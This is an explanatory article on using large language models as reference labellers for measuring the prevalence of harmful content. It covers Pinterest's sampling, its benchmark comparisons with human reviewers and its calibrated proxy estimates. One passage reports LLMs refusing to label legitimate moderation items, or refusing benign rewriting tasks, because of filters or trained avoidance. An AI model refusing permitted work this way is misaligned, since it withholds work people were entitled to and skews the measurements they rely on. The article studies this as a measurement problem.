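# Using a large language model as the reference labeller for harmful-content prevalence, and how its errors carry into proxy estimates

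## What prevalence measures and where the labels come from

Prevalence is the share of what people see on an online platform that falls into some category of content, usually one the platform forbids. A platform estimates it by sampling what its users saw, labelling each item as violating or not, and calculating the proportion that violates. People did this labelling for years, but Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, now uses a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose AI system that labels each post based on the written policy and the post's images and text. Pinterest then treats those labels as the standard for a second, cheaper estimate, which it computes for its product experiments from scores its software already gives to posts. An error in the LLM's labels can therefore affect a decision about a product feature.

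### Views, not posts

An *impression* is one showing of one content item to one user. *Prevalence* is the share of impressions, in a given period and population, that went to content in a given category. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe Pinterest's system and write the daily figure as

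θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of impressions that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a platform shows only three items in a day. A recipe gets 9,000 impressions, a holiday photograph gets 990, and a video that breaks the rules gets 10. The share of violating items is 33%, but prevalence is 0.1%, because only 10 of the 10,000 impressions were of the violating video. If the recipe and the video swapped impression counts, prevalence would rise to 90% while the share of violating items stayed at 33%.

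Facebook (2019) compared the measure to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air that people breathe. Under this approach, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The measure assumes that the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of times people view it, as Meta explains in *Prevalence*, its standing description of the metric. This simplification gives a view of a photograph that barely breaks the nudity rules the same weight as a view of hardcore pornography. It also counts a thousand impressions the same whether they went to a thousand people or to one person a thousand times. To address the second problem, Dobi and colleagues suggest also reporting the fraction of daily users who saw at least one violating item, though they leave its full treatment to future work.

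Platforms must also define a view. Meta counts one view when a post appears on a user's screen and another when the user clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Its labellers review the whole post even if the sampled view showed only part of it. Meta's prevalence figure covers the surfaces that account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, and excludes private messages.

### What reports and removals leave out

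Every large platform already receives user reports, which are easy to count, but Dobi and colleagues give three reasons for measuring prevalence as well. Users under-report many harms, some seek out the forbidden content and don't want to report it, and rare categories get too few reports to follow a trend with statistical confidence. They add that across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. The weak correlation doesn't show which measure is more accurate, but it does mean that a team watching only reports would miss much of the movement in measured prevalence.

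Removal statistics have a different gap because they omit posts that neither the platform's software nor its users caught. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its systems had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. By 2021, that share was over 97%, according to Facebook (2021). But the share counts only content that Facebook removed, so it could reach 100% on a platform full of undetected hate speech. Facebook gave this as its reason for putting prevalence first.

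Speed of removal can also be a misleading measure of harm. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, which announced YouTube's prevalence metric, compares a violating video that stayed up for more than 24 hours and drew 100 views with one that reached thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. The first video did less harm even though it stayed up longer. Prevalence counts both videos by their views, and it also counts videos that were never removed, provided that the labellers recognise them as violating.

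### From human reviewers to an LLM

In the first published figures, human reviewers decided which content was violating. YouTube began tracking its Violative View Rate in 2017 and first published it for the last quarter of 2020, when 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views went to violating videos. YouTube said this was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017, which implies a rate above 0.5% at that time. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the sampled videos to reviewers and aggregates their decisions, excluding spam.

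Google, YouTube's parent company, hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to examine the procedure. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, called it "thoroughly sensible". He worked from company documents, interviews with Google's data scientists and illustrative summary data, so his conclusion is better evidence about the statistical method than about whether the reviewers judged the videos correctly.

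Meta also relied on human labellers. It may have two people review a sampled item, with a third to break a tie, and it warns that their mistakes can affect the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%, a rise of about half. Meta said the increase was only apparent, because it had improved its reviewers' training and changed their workflow, which altered how they labelled the samples. Changes to the written rules can also move the figure. YouTube's Violative View Rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

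Labelling errors matter more because these harms are rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain seven or eight violations, and a labeller who wrongly flagged another seven or eight would double the estimate. For some categories, Meta finds so few violations that it publishes only an upper limit.

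Pinterest used to have three people label each item and took the majority answer. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that the company replaced them with an LLM, mainly for cost and speed. Measurement that had been monthly or quarterly became daily, and the system had run for more than a year when Dobi and colleagues described it. Meta said in March 2026 that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

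The next report also showed a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to LLMs it had deployed in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but the labelling tools had also changed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, as the change in reviewer training had done on Instagram. Another problem arises if the same model, or a closely related one, both removes posts and labels the sample, because a violation it misclassifies as harmless stays up and is then counted as harmless. Pinterest tries to avoid this by keeping its LLM labeller separate from its enforcement models, whose scores help decide which items enter the sample but are never used as labels.

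### Valid, reliable, or neither

Whoever does the labelling, a prevalence metric needs *validity* (it correctly measures what it is supposed to measure) and *reliability* (repeated measurements agree). *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023), a University of Michigan report, discusses these qualities in relation to a metric from TrustLab, a company that tracks harmful content from outside the platforms and that funded the report. TrustLab's contractors search for sensitive topics, and the company computes the fraction of top results that are harmful.

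Many of Resnick and colleagues' concerns arise because TrustLab measures prevalence from outside the platform. TrustLab cannot see which searches real users make, and a contractor's new account may get different results from an account with years of history. A platform that samples its own impression logs has neither problem, but it still has labelling error, which takes two numbers to describe.

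*Recall*, written r, is the share of truly violating items that the labeller marks as violating. The *false positive rate*, f, is the share of truly non-violating items that the labeller marks as violating. In an example that Resnick and colleagues give, raters recognise 70% of harmful items and correctly clear 90% of harmless ones, so r is 0.7 and f is 0.1. If half the items are harmful, the share of harmful labels will be

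0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

and the reported figure is 40% when the truth is 50%. More labels of the same quality would not help. They would only bring the estimate closer to 40%.

The calculation assumes that each item is either harmful or harmless, whatever the raters think. Resnick and colleagues also consider an alternative view, on which an item that 70 of 100 trained raters would call harmful is 70% harmful. On that view, 40% correctly measures a different quantity, the average proportion of raters who would object, and needs no correction. Pinterest takes the first view. Dobi and colleagues write that when its specialists re-examine the LLM's false positives, they typically find material close to the policy line, which users may well dislike seeing. Pinterest still counts these labels as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

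Tian and colleagues use "reliability" more narrowly, for agreement between labellers beyond chance, and distinguish it from *correctness*, which is agreement with experts. High reliability with low correctness means that the labellers are all making the same mistake. An LLM is especially prone to this because, when one model with one prompt labels the whole sample, a misreading of the policy can recur in every item of the same kind, and the results will still look steady from day to day.

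### Experiments and classifier scores

A platform-wide figure cannot show whether a particular product change raised or lowered exposure to a category. To measure that, platforms run randomised experiments, also called A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to groups called *arms*. The control arm keeps the existing product, and a treatment arm gets the change. Because assignment is random, a difference between the arms larger than random variation would produce is evidence that the change had an effect. The *treatment effect* on prevalence is the prevalence in the treatment arm minus the prevalence in the control arm.

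Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, and labelling a fresh sample with the LLM for every arm every day would cost too much. It therefore uses *classifier scores*. The classifier is an existing production model that gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for a category, and a higher score means the item is more likely to belong to it. A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance, so Pinterest uses the LLM's labels to estimate how often items with a given score belong to the category.

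*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence in the arms of an experiment. From the labelled sample, Pinterest computes the share of impressions in each score range that went to items the LLM placed in the category. These shares form the *calibration table*. For any arm, Pinterest then needs only the impression logs and the scores. It counts the arm's impressions in each score range and applies the table's shares to those counts. The result is the *proxy*, which Xu and colleagues call a surrogate. In one experiment, the treatment filtered out every item scoring 0.70 or more for a certain category, and the proxy was the product team's main measure of how far exposure had dropped.

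Xu and colleagues do not name the two categories in that experiment. The categories they do name, such as recipes, gardening and AI-generated content, are not harms, although Pinterest's trust and safety teams also use the system. In the control arm, the unnamed categories made up roughly 1.3% and 3.6% of impressions, many times nudity's share on Facebook. The published results are therefore more direct evidence about moderately common content than about very rare violations.

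### The chain of measurement

An experiment's verdict thus depends on a series of earlier judgments, each of which takes the one before it as its standard.

| Link | What it is | Its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The definition of a violation in force that day | None within the chain |
| Experts | Policy authors, and specialists with thorough training in applying the policy | The written policy |
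| Gold set | A fixed collection of items that the specialists have labelled | The experts' reading of the policy |
| LLM | A particular model with a particular prompt | The gold set |
| Labelled sample | Items from live traffic with the LLM's labels; weighted by impressions, they give the *LLM reference* | The LLM's judgment |
| Calibration table | The share of impressions in each score range that the LLM places in the category | The labelled sample |
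| Proxy | A prevalence estimate for an arm, from scores and logs | The LLM reference |
| Experiment verdict | The finding that prevalence rose, fell or did not detectably change | The proxy |

Specialists give the most trustworthy labels, but they are few and expensive, a trade-off Tian and colleagues call the "Pyramid of Truth". Pinterest therefore has specialists label the gold set, which it uses to test all other labellers, human or machine. An LLM and its prompt must reach a minimum standard on the gold set before Pinterest launches a metric. Pinterest also sends a random subset of each day's labelled items to human reviewers to see the LLM's errors on live traffic.

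Xu and colleagues treat the LLM's labels as the "reference ground truth" and check the proxy against them. They argue that any remaining label error is common to the LLM reference and the proxy calibrated against it, and so does not affect a comparison between the two. The argument is largely sound for that comparison, but it also means the comparison cannot detect errors the two share. If the LLM mistakes ordinary swimwear for nudity, for example, the calibration table records the swimwear as nudity, the proxy reproduces the inflated figure, and an audit against fresh LLM labels finds close agreement. Only a check against the judgments of people who know the policy would reveal the mistake.

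## Choosing the LLM as the reference labeller

A platform that measures prevalence has to decide whose labels count as correct. It could use its own enforcement scores, a single human reviewer, the majority vote of three reviewers, policy specialists, or an LLM whose prompt contains the policy. Pinterest switched from the majority vote of three reviewers to an LLM, which was much cheaper and faster. Its first published tests suggest that the LLM's labels were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer's on some measures but much worse on the false positive rate, which matters most when violations are rare.

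### Five sources of labels

Enforcement scores are the most readily available source of labels, because the platform's classifiers already score every item. But if the platform counted everything above some score as violating, it would be judging its enforcement by the same scores it enforces on. Enforcement filters out high-scoring items, so the violations that still reach users tend to have low scores, and a threshold would miss them. In the Pinterest experiment that filtered out every item scoring 0.70 or more for one category, a metric that counted only those items would have put prevalence in the treatment arm at about zero. Xu and colleagues report that the LLM placed 2.9% of that arm's impressions in the category.

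Human reviewers can recognise violations that the classifier missed. One non-expert reviewer makes many mistakes, though, and a majority vote of three makes fewer but costs three times as much. Specialists are the most accurate, but there are far too few of them to supply the 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day that Dobi and colleagues list as typical budgets for a single policy area.

An LLM can supply that many labels, and its mistakes are easier to correct than those of human reviewers. Tian and colleagues point out that retraining reviewers around the world is slow and expensive, whereas engineers can change an LLM's labelling in seconds by editing the prompt. But one careless edit can also shift every label at once.

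### How much cheaper and faster

Pinterest's papers give different figures for the savings from using an LLM. Tian and colleagues report that it cut costs more than 30-fold and turnaround time 10-fold. Dobi and colleagues report a cost saving of more than 10-fold and a speed-up of about 15-fold. A table in the same paper gives a cost reduction of about 95% per thousand labels, or about 20-fold.

Different baselines may explain part of the gap. The 30-fold figure is relative to three reviewers per item, while the 10-fold figure is relative to "a human-only review workflow". If that workflow used one reviewer per item, the two figures would describe the same saving. Neither paper gives prices, so it's hard to check this.

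Much of the LLM's cost comes from the policy text, which Pinterest sends with every item. The policy takes roughly 3,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), each image about 400, and the answer at most 100. Pinterest reduces the cost by caching the prompt and submitting items in batches.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. Its authors work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. The reviewers cost $974 and the models cost between $25 and $459, so the models were about 2 to 39 times cheaper. The most expensive model was the least accurate, while the two most accurate cost $28 and $56. A 10-fold or 30-fold saving is therefore plausible, but it depends on the model and how it is run.

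### The adult-content benchmark

Tian and colleagues tested eight LLM configurations on a gold set of adult content labelled by specialists, with roughly equal numbers of violating and non-violating items and a wide range of images. They report results as percentage-point differences from one non-expert human reviewer. They used a "balanced" prompt, designed for good results overall, and a "min FPR" prompt, designed to produce few false positives.

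| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | +3.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (min FPR) | −6.7 | +17.3 | −1.2 | +39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (balanced) | −10.9 | +22.6 | −2.7 | +57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (min FPR) | −7.0 | +19.5 | −1.0 | +43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | −6.9 | +22.5 | −0.5 | +47.7 |
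| GPT-4.1 (balanced) | −3.2 | +9.0 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-4o (balanced) | −4.1 | +6.6 | −1.5 | +18.9 |
| GPT-5 (min FPR) | −5.8 | −10.3 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 (balanced) | +0.9 | +13.5 | +3.1 | +16.5 |

F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy. Dobi and colleagues cite this benchmark as showing that the LLM came within about 3.2% of human accuracy and 0.5% of human F1, and they conclude that it "performs on par with human review". They call these differences relative, but in the table they are percentage points. Only the GPT-4.1 row matches both numbers, and its false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher than the single reviewer's.

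The published differences contain enough information to estimate the actual rates. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of non-violating items that the labeller correctly clears. If w is the share of gold-set items that violate the policy, the GPT-4.1 row gives

9.0w − 20.0(1 − w) = −3.2

so w is about 0.58, and the other LLM rows give nearly the same value. The reported changes in precision and F1 then fit a single reviewer with a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 14%. For GPT-4.1 the corresponding rates are about 84% and 34%. In a gold set of 1,000 items, the counts would be roughly as follows.

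| | One reviewer | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating items flagged (of 580) | 435 | 487 |
| Violating items missed | 145 | 93 |
| Non-violating items flagged (of 420) | 57 | 141 |
| Non-violating items cleared | 363 | 279 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 catches 52 more violations and wrongly flags 84 more harmless items, yet F1 hardly moves. The reason is in the formula:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

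TP is the number of violations flagged, FP the number of harmless items flagged, and FN the number of violations missed. The formula leaves out the number of harmless items correctly cleared. In a gold set that is more than half violations, the extra violations a labeller catches by flagging more items can make up for the extra false alarms. On live traffic, where harmless views may outnumber violating ones by a thousand to one, the same change would add far more false alarms than catches.

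GPT-4.1's false positive rate on ordinary Pinterest posts must be far lower than the one-third it had on the gold set, which deliberately includes many rare and difficult cases. A picture of a garden is much easier to clear than a picture of a swimsuit. The live rate can't be worked out from the parity claim or the 20-point gap. Tian and colleagues also note that Pinterest's production systems combine several labellers, so no single row describes the system in use.

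The ranking of the two GPT-5 prompts depends on the measure. The balanced prompt has the highest F1 of any LLM configuration in the table, 3.1 points above the single reviewer's, but its false positive rate is 16.5 points higher than the reviewer's. The other GPT-5 prompt is the only LLM configuration that doesn't exceed the reviewer's false positive rate, but it misses more violations and has the lowest F1 in the table. It could well be the better choice for a rare category despite its F1. Dobi and colleagues accordingly have their prompt writers minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

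### Newer models and two more policies

Dobi and colleagues later tested newer models in two unnamed policy areas. The baseline is again one trained, non-expert reviewer, and the specialists' labels are the standard. For area A, the specialists had rechecked the gold set once, and engineers had tuned the prompts to reduce false positives. For area B, the LLMs used a production prompt that the specialists had not yet reviewed. The numbers are again differences in percentage points.

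| Labeller | A: recall | A: F1 | A: false positive rate | B: recall | B: F1 | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | +3.4 | −1.9 | +2.8 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5 (baseline prompt) | −8.4 | −8.5 | +4.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −3.8 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
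| GPT-5.4 (full policy document) | +2.0 | +0.2 | +2.3 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −8.8 | −2.7 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three LLM calls | −5.0 | −1.8 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

These results are much better than those for adult content. The largest excess in the false positive rate is 4.5 points, compared with 57.2 in the earlier benchmark. Better models may be the reason, but the policies, prompts and gold sets also changed, and comparing the two tables does not show how much each change contributed.

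Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the single reviewer on F1 in both areas, though only by 0.2 points in area A, so Dobi and colleagues understate its performance when they write that the best individual models trail the reviewer modestly. It gets the higher F1 by flagging more content, both harmful and benign, and its false positive rate is more than 3 points above the reviewer's. Claude Opus 4.6 produces fewer false positives than the reviewer in area A but more in area B, so a model that flags cautiously under one policy and prompt may not do so under another.

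All of these rows describe particular model versions at the time of the tests. They show how far labellers can differ, but are a much weaker guide to which provider is best now.

### Majority votes

A majority vote of three labellers helps most when their errors are independent. If each has a false positive rate f, the chance that at least two wrongly flag a harmless item is 3f² − 2f³. With three independent reviewers who each perform like the single reviewer estimated above, a majority vote would lower the false positive rate from about 14% to about 5% and raise recall from 75% to 84%. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, the false positive rate fell only to about 11% and recall rose only to about 79%, evidently because human reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items.

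LLMs can share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper on panels of LLM judges, found that the best single judge outperformed the panel. Because the judges' errors were highly correlated, the weaker judges mostly voted alike and outvoted the best one.

Pinterest's results are more encouraging. In area A, the LLM majority had the same false positive rate as the two most conservative models, GPT-5.4 on high reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6, and higher recall than either. In area B, it was within a point of the single reviewer on recall, F1 and the false positive rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had a higher F1 than the majority in both areas, so the reason to prefer the majority is its lower false positive rate. Three calls also cost about three times as much as one, which would reduce a 30-fold saving to 10-fold.

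A vote also needs a rule for missing answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a panel of 14 LLMs that judged whether other models' outputs were valid. A "valid" verdict needed a fixed eight votes, so every missing answer counted as a vote against it. The panel's largest error was 14.8%, not much better than the 17.6% of the worst single model. When the researchers cut the share of missing answers from 9.7% to 3.5%, the largest error fell to 4.8%. A moderation panel that needs a fixed number of votes to flag an item would likewise count a missing answer as a vote to clear it.

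### Comparisons outside Pinterest

Independent studies also find large differences between models, kinds of content and languages. Levi and colleagues tested six models on videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 videos in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The models had overall F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the professional reviewers. The comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, because a senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions.

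F1 is also misleading here. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the joint-highest F1 of 0.91, wrongly flagged about 23% of the videos that did not belong to a category, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o, which had a lower F1 of 0.87, and about 2% for the human reviewers. GPT-4o's weakness was missing violations, and its recall varied widely by subject, from 0.92 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco to 0.64 for death, injury and military conflict.

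About two-thirds of the videos were in languages other than English, and the models generally did worse on them, though Levi and colleagues give no scores by language. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Some errors were unrelated to translation. For example, two models flagged a video about a lawn-care company titled "grass dealer". In another case, the models recognised a fictional serial killer whom the human reviewer had missed.

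An LLM's false positive rate can vary widely from one policy to another. Google's *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, a model that is now several generations old, against trained raters on 50,000 English comments. With examples in the prompt chosen to resemble each comment, the larger version of the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of a set of 10,000 harmless comments under the election misinformation policy. On the same set, it wrongly flagged 7.5% under violent extremism, 12.7% under hate speech and 16.1% under harassment. A modern model would probably do better, but a platform still couldn't assume that a false positive rate measured under one policy applies to another.

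*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports more favourable results. It compared LLMs with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky and with two human moderators. For rudeness, the LLMs agreed with the service on 84–91% of posts, and the humans agreed with one another on 83–92%. Agreement rates were different for intolerance and threats, and no model came first on all three. Simple agreement counts the easy posts that both labellers clear, so it can be high even when they disagree about most of the violations.

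Models don't all err in the same direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that Mistral labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and Qwen labelled 53.3%, while Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive posts. Mistral and Qwen would inflate a prevalence estimate and Zephyr would probably lower it, so replacing one model with another could look like a large change in what users saw.

### What "ground truth" means here

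Human labels are also imperfect. Thomas and colleagues re-examined 400 comments on which the LLM and the raters had disagreed. Depending on the policy, they sided with the raters on 43–52% of the comments and with the LLM on 34–49%, and the rest lacked enough context to decide. Some of the LLM's apparent errors were therefore probably rater errors, though the researchers were not trained policy raters and their verdicts are not final.

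Labellers disagree mostly on difficult cases. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments about immigration without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 96.3% of the comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously, but on only 71.8% of the others. When the LLM differed from the expert, it had often taken an ambiguous comment to be about immigrants, or labelled criticism of immigration policy as hostility to immigrants. The expert labelled comments as hostile only if they demeaned migrants as a group.

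A written rubric settles such cases by stating where the line is. When Xu and colleagues call the LLM's labels ground truth, they mean the labels give prevalence "as defined by the labeling rubric". A reference figure of 2% means 2% of impressions went to items that one LLM, with one prompt, judged to fit the rubric. The figure is correct to the extent that specialists applying the same rubric would agree with those judgments. It does not measure how many users were upset, or whether the rubric draws the line sensibly.

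### The assumptions

A platform that takes the LLM's labels as the truth for prevalence relies on five assumptions:

1. The prompt conveys the whole policy accurately.
2. The model receives what the user saw, including any context that affects the judgment.
3. Items without a label violate the policy about as often as items with one.
4. Labelling errors are few compared with true violations.
5. Error rates stay the same over time and across countries, languages and kinds of content.

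Small differences in how much of the policy the prompt includes can change the model's error rates. In Pinterest's area A, the GPT-5.4 configuration with the complete policy document had a recall 10 points higher than the high-reasoning configuration, and a false positive rate 5 points higher. But more text isn't always better. When Thomas and colleagues put all four policies into one prompt, PaLM 2's accuracy fell under every policy. The largest drop was 13.7 points, for election misinformation, which came last in the prompt.

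Pinterest sends the LLM an item's image or selected video frames, its title and its text metadata. A user also sees what surrounds the item, which can determine whether it is harmful. Google's raters could see the page and the conversation around a comment, and they could not have judged some comments without them. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" could be a threat or a remark about a video game.

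For video, the measured rate can depend on whether the model labels the full video or a sample of frames. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran automated accounts in France, Italy and Sweden that posed as users aged 13 to 40. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the videos TikTok showed these accounts, once from the full video and once from eight frames with the caption and transcript. The full video gave harm rates 3 to 12 percentage points higher. In an earlier test on 300 videos, however, the eight-frame labels had agreed slightly better with native speakers, so the full-video method was not clearly more accurate.

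An LLM may refuse to label an item because its provider's filter blocks the request or because its training makes it avoid the subject. Refusals are unlikely to be random, since explicit content is more likely both to violate a policy and to be refused. Saffari and Pierri had a refusal rate of 1.1% and warn that it led them to under-count the most explicit harms. The refusals made little difference to their totals, because 1.1% is small compared with the roughly a quarter to a half of videos that the model labelled as harmful.

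For a rare harm, the same refusal rate could make the estimate far too low. If prevalence is about 0.1%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views contains around 10 violations, while a refusal rate of 1.1% leaves 110 views without a label. If the LLM labels five of those violations correctly and refuses to label the other five, dropping the refusals would cut measured prevalence roughly in half.

Refusal rates also vary between models. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful text without the hate, and they refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusals were most common in the dataset with the most references to social groups. Labelling is a different task, so these rates may not carry over, but a similar pattern would make hate speech against some groups harder to measure than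 against others.

An LLM can be accurate on the items it labels and still bias an estimate through the items it leaves unlabelled. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used several tools to infer the race of American voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool, but it labelled only half of them. A conventional classifier did slightly better on the voters Haiku labelled. Those Haiku left unlabelled were disproportionately older Black voters, so its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years.

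A platform can turn off some provider filters, as Levi and colleagues did, but the model may still decline to answer. Rewording the prompt can reduce refusals, but in the study by Pipal and colleagues, every wording that did so also reduced accuracy on the labelled names. A safer approach is to send unlabelled items to human reviewers and publish the refusal rate beside the estimate. Pinterest's three papers do not report a refusal rate or how the system treats unlabelled items.

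If the LLM wrongly labels one in every thousand harmless views as harmful, the prevalence estimate for a harm as rare as nudity on Facebook could more than double.

**Stability.** If the LLM's errors stayed constant, the metric's trend might be informative even if its level were wrong. A new model can change those errors. In Pinterest's area A, moving from GPT-5 with its baseline prompt to GPT-5.4 on high reasoning lowered the false positive rate on the gold set by 7.2 points. Dobi and colleagues therefore fix the model version where they can, though a provider may eventually withdraw it. Even a fixed model can become less accurate as users invent new slang or ways to evade the rules.

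The labeller's errors can also differ between groups measured at the same time. Saffari and Pierri measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their best configuration reached only 0.42 overall, with better agreement for Italian content than for French or Swedish. In the uncorrected figures, the 40-year-old persona encountered the most harmful content in Italy. Correcting for precision and recall in each country put France first at about 49%, ahead of Italy at about 38% and Sweden at about 33%. The new order is also uncertain because the corrections rest on only 100 videos per country, but the original ranking may have reflected differences in the labeller's errors as much as differences in the content.

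Some differences depend on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on slurs that members of the targeted groups had reclaimed. The models agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30), and one moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful. A reference labeller with the same fault would overcount hate speech in communities that use these words among themselves. A product change that showed users more posts from those communities would then appear to increase users' exposure to hate speech.

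## Drawing the sample and computing the reference figure

Tens of millions of items can receive an impression on a large platform in a day, but Pinterest's LLM labels at most about 100,000 of them for any one policy area. Pinterest therefore samples items with many impressions and high classifier scores more often than others, and corrects for this when it computes prevalence. The result is the LLM reference, which Pinterest later uses to calibrate the proxy.

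### Oversampling and down-weighting

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube sampled videos for its human reviewers. To get within 20% of the true prevalence, YouTube needed roughly 100 violating videos in the sample. If prevalence is 0.1% and the platform samples in proportion to views, finding 100 violations takes about 100,000 labels.

Classifier scores can reduce that number. For example, Facebook's *ml_sampler*, an open-source program that the company has since archived, makes a high-scoring record two or three times as likely to enter the sample, then gives it a half or a third of the weight in the calculation. The same principle underlies sampling in proportion to size. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau worked out the theory of that method in 1943, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field.

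Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the item's impressions that day and s is its classifier score. The exponents ν and γ control how much impressions and scores count. With both set to 1, the weight is essentially impressions times score, and with γ at 0 the score has no effect. The small constant ε gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. If an item has no score yet, Pinterest can give it the day's median score, so that new content stays in the running.

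An item's draw probability p is its weight w divided by the sum of all the weights. Pinterest's software generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A larger weight makes a small result more likely. The software can do this in a single pass through the logs, holding only the current selection in memory.

This procedure never picks the same item twice, whereas the formula below is for draws that allow repeats. The difference is negligible if every item has a small chance of selection, but Liu warns that it can bias the estimate when a few very popular videos account for much of the total weight. Dobi and colleagues found that both kinds of draw gave similar estimates in large populations, and they describe a version of the formula for draws without repeats.

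### The estimator on five items

Pinterest computes prevalence with the *Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator*:

θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

Both sums run over the sampled items. Yᵢ is 1 if the LLM labels item i as violating and 0 otherwise. Dividing by pᵢ gives less weight to items that were more likely to enter the sample. The numerator is proportional to an estimate of violating impressions, and the denominator to an estimate of all impressions.

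Suppose a platform shows five items, with 10,000 impressions in total. Two of them, an explicit photo and an explicit drawing, violate the policy. Together they have 1,500 impressions, so the true prevalence is 15%. The classifier gives the drawing a low score. The table shows what 1,000 draws, with repeats allowed, would produce on average.

| Item | Impressions (C) | Score (s) | Draw probability (p) | Draws | C / p | Draws × C / p |
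|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Recipe | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 150 | 20,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Explicit drawing | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Swimsuit | 500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 250 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Explicit photo | 500 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 400 | 1,250 | 500,000 |

Half the draws are of violating items, so an unweighted count would put prevalence at 50%. The estimator gives

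θ̂ = (1,000,000 + 500,000) / 10,000,000 = 15%

The last column is proportional to impressions because the draw probability cancels out. An item enters the sample p × 1,000 times on average and adds C/p each time, for an average total of 1,000 × C. Different scores would change the number of draws but not this total. The drawing therefore counts for its full 1,000 impressions even though the classifier nearly missed it.

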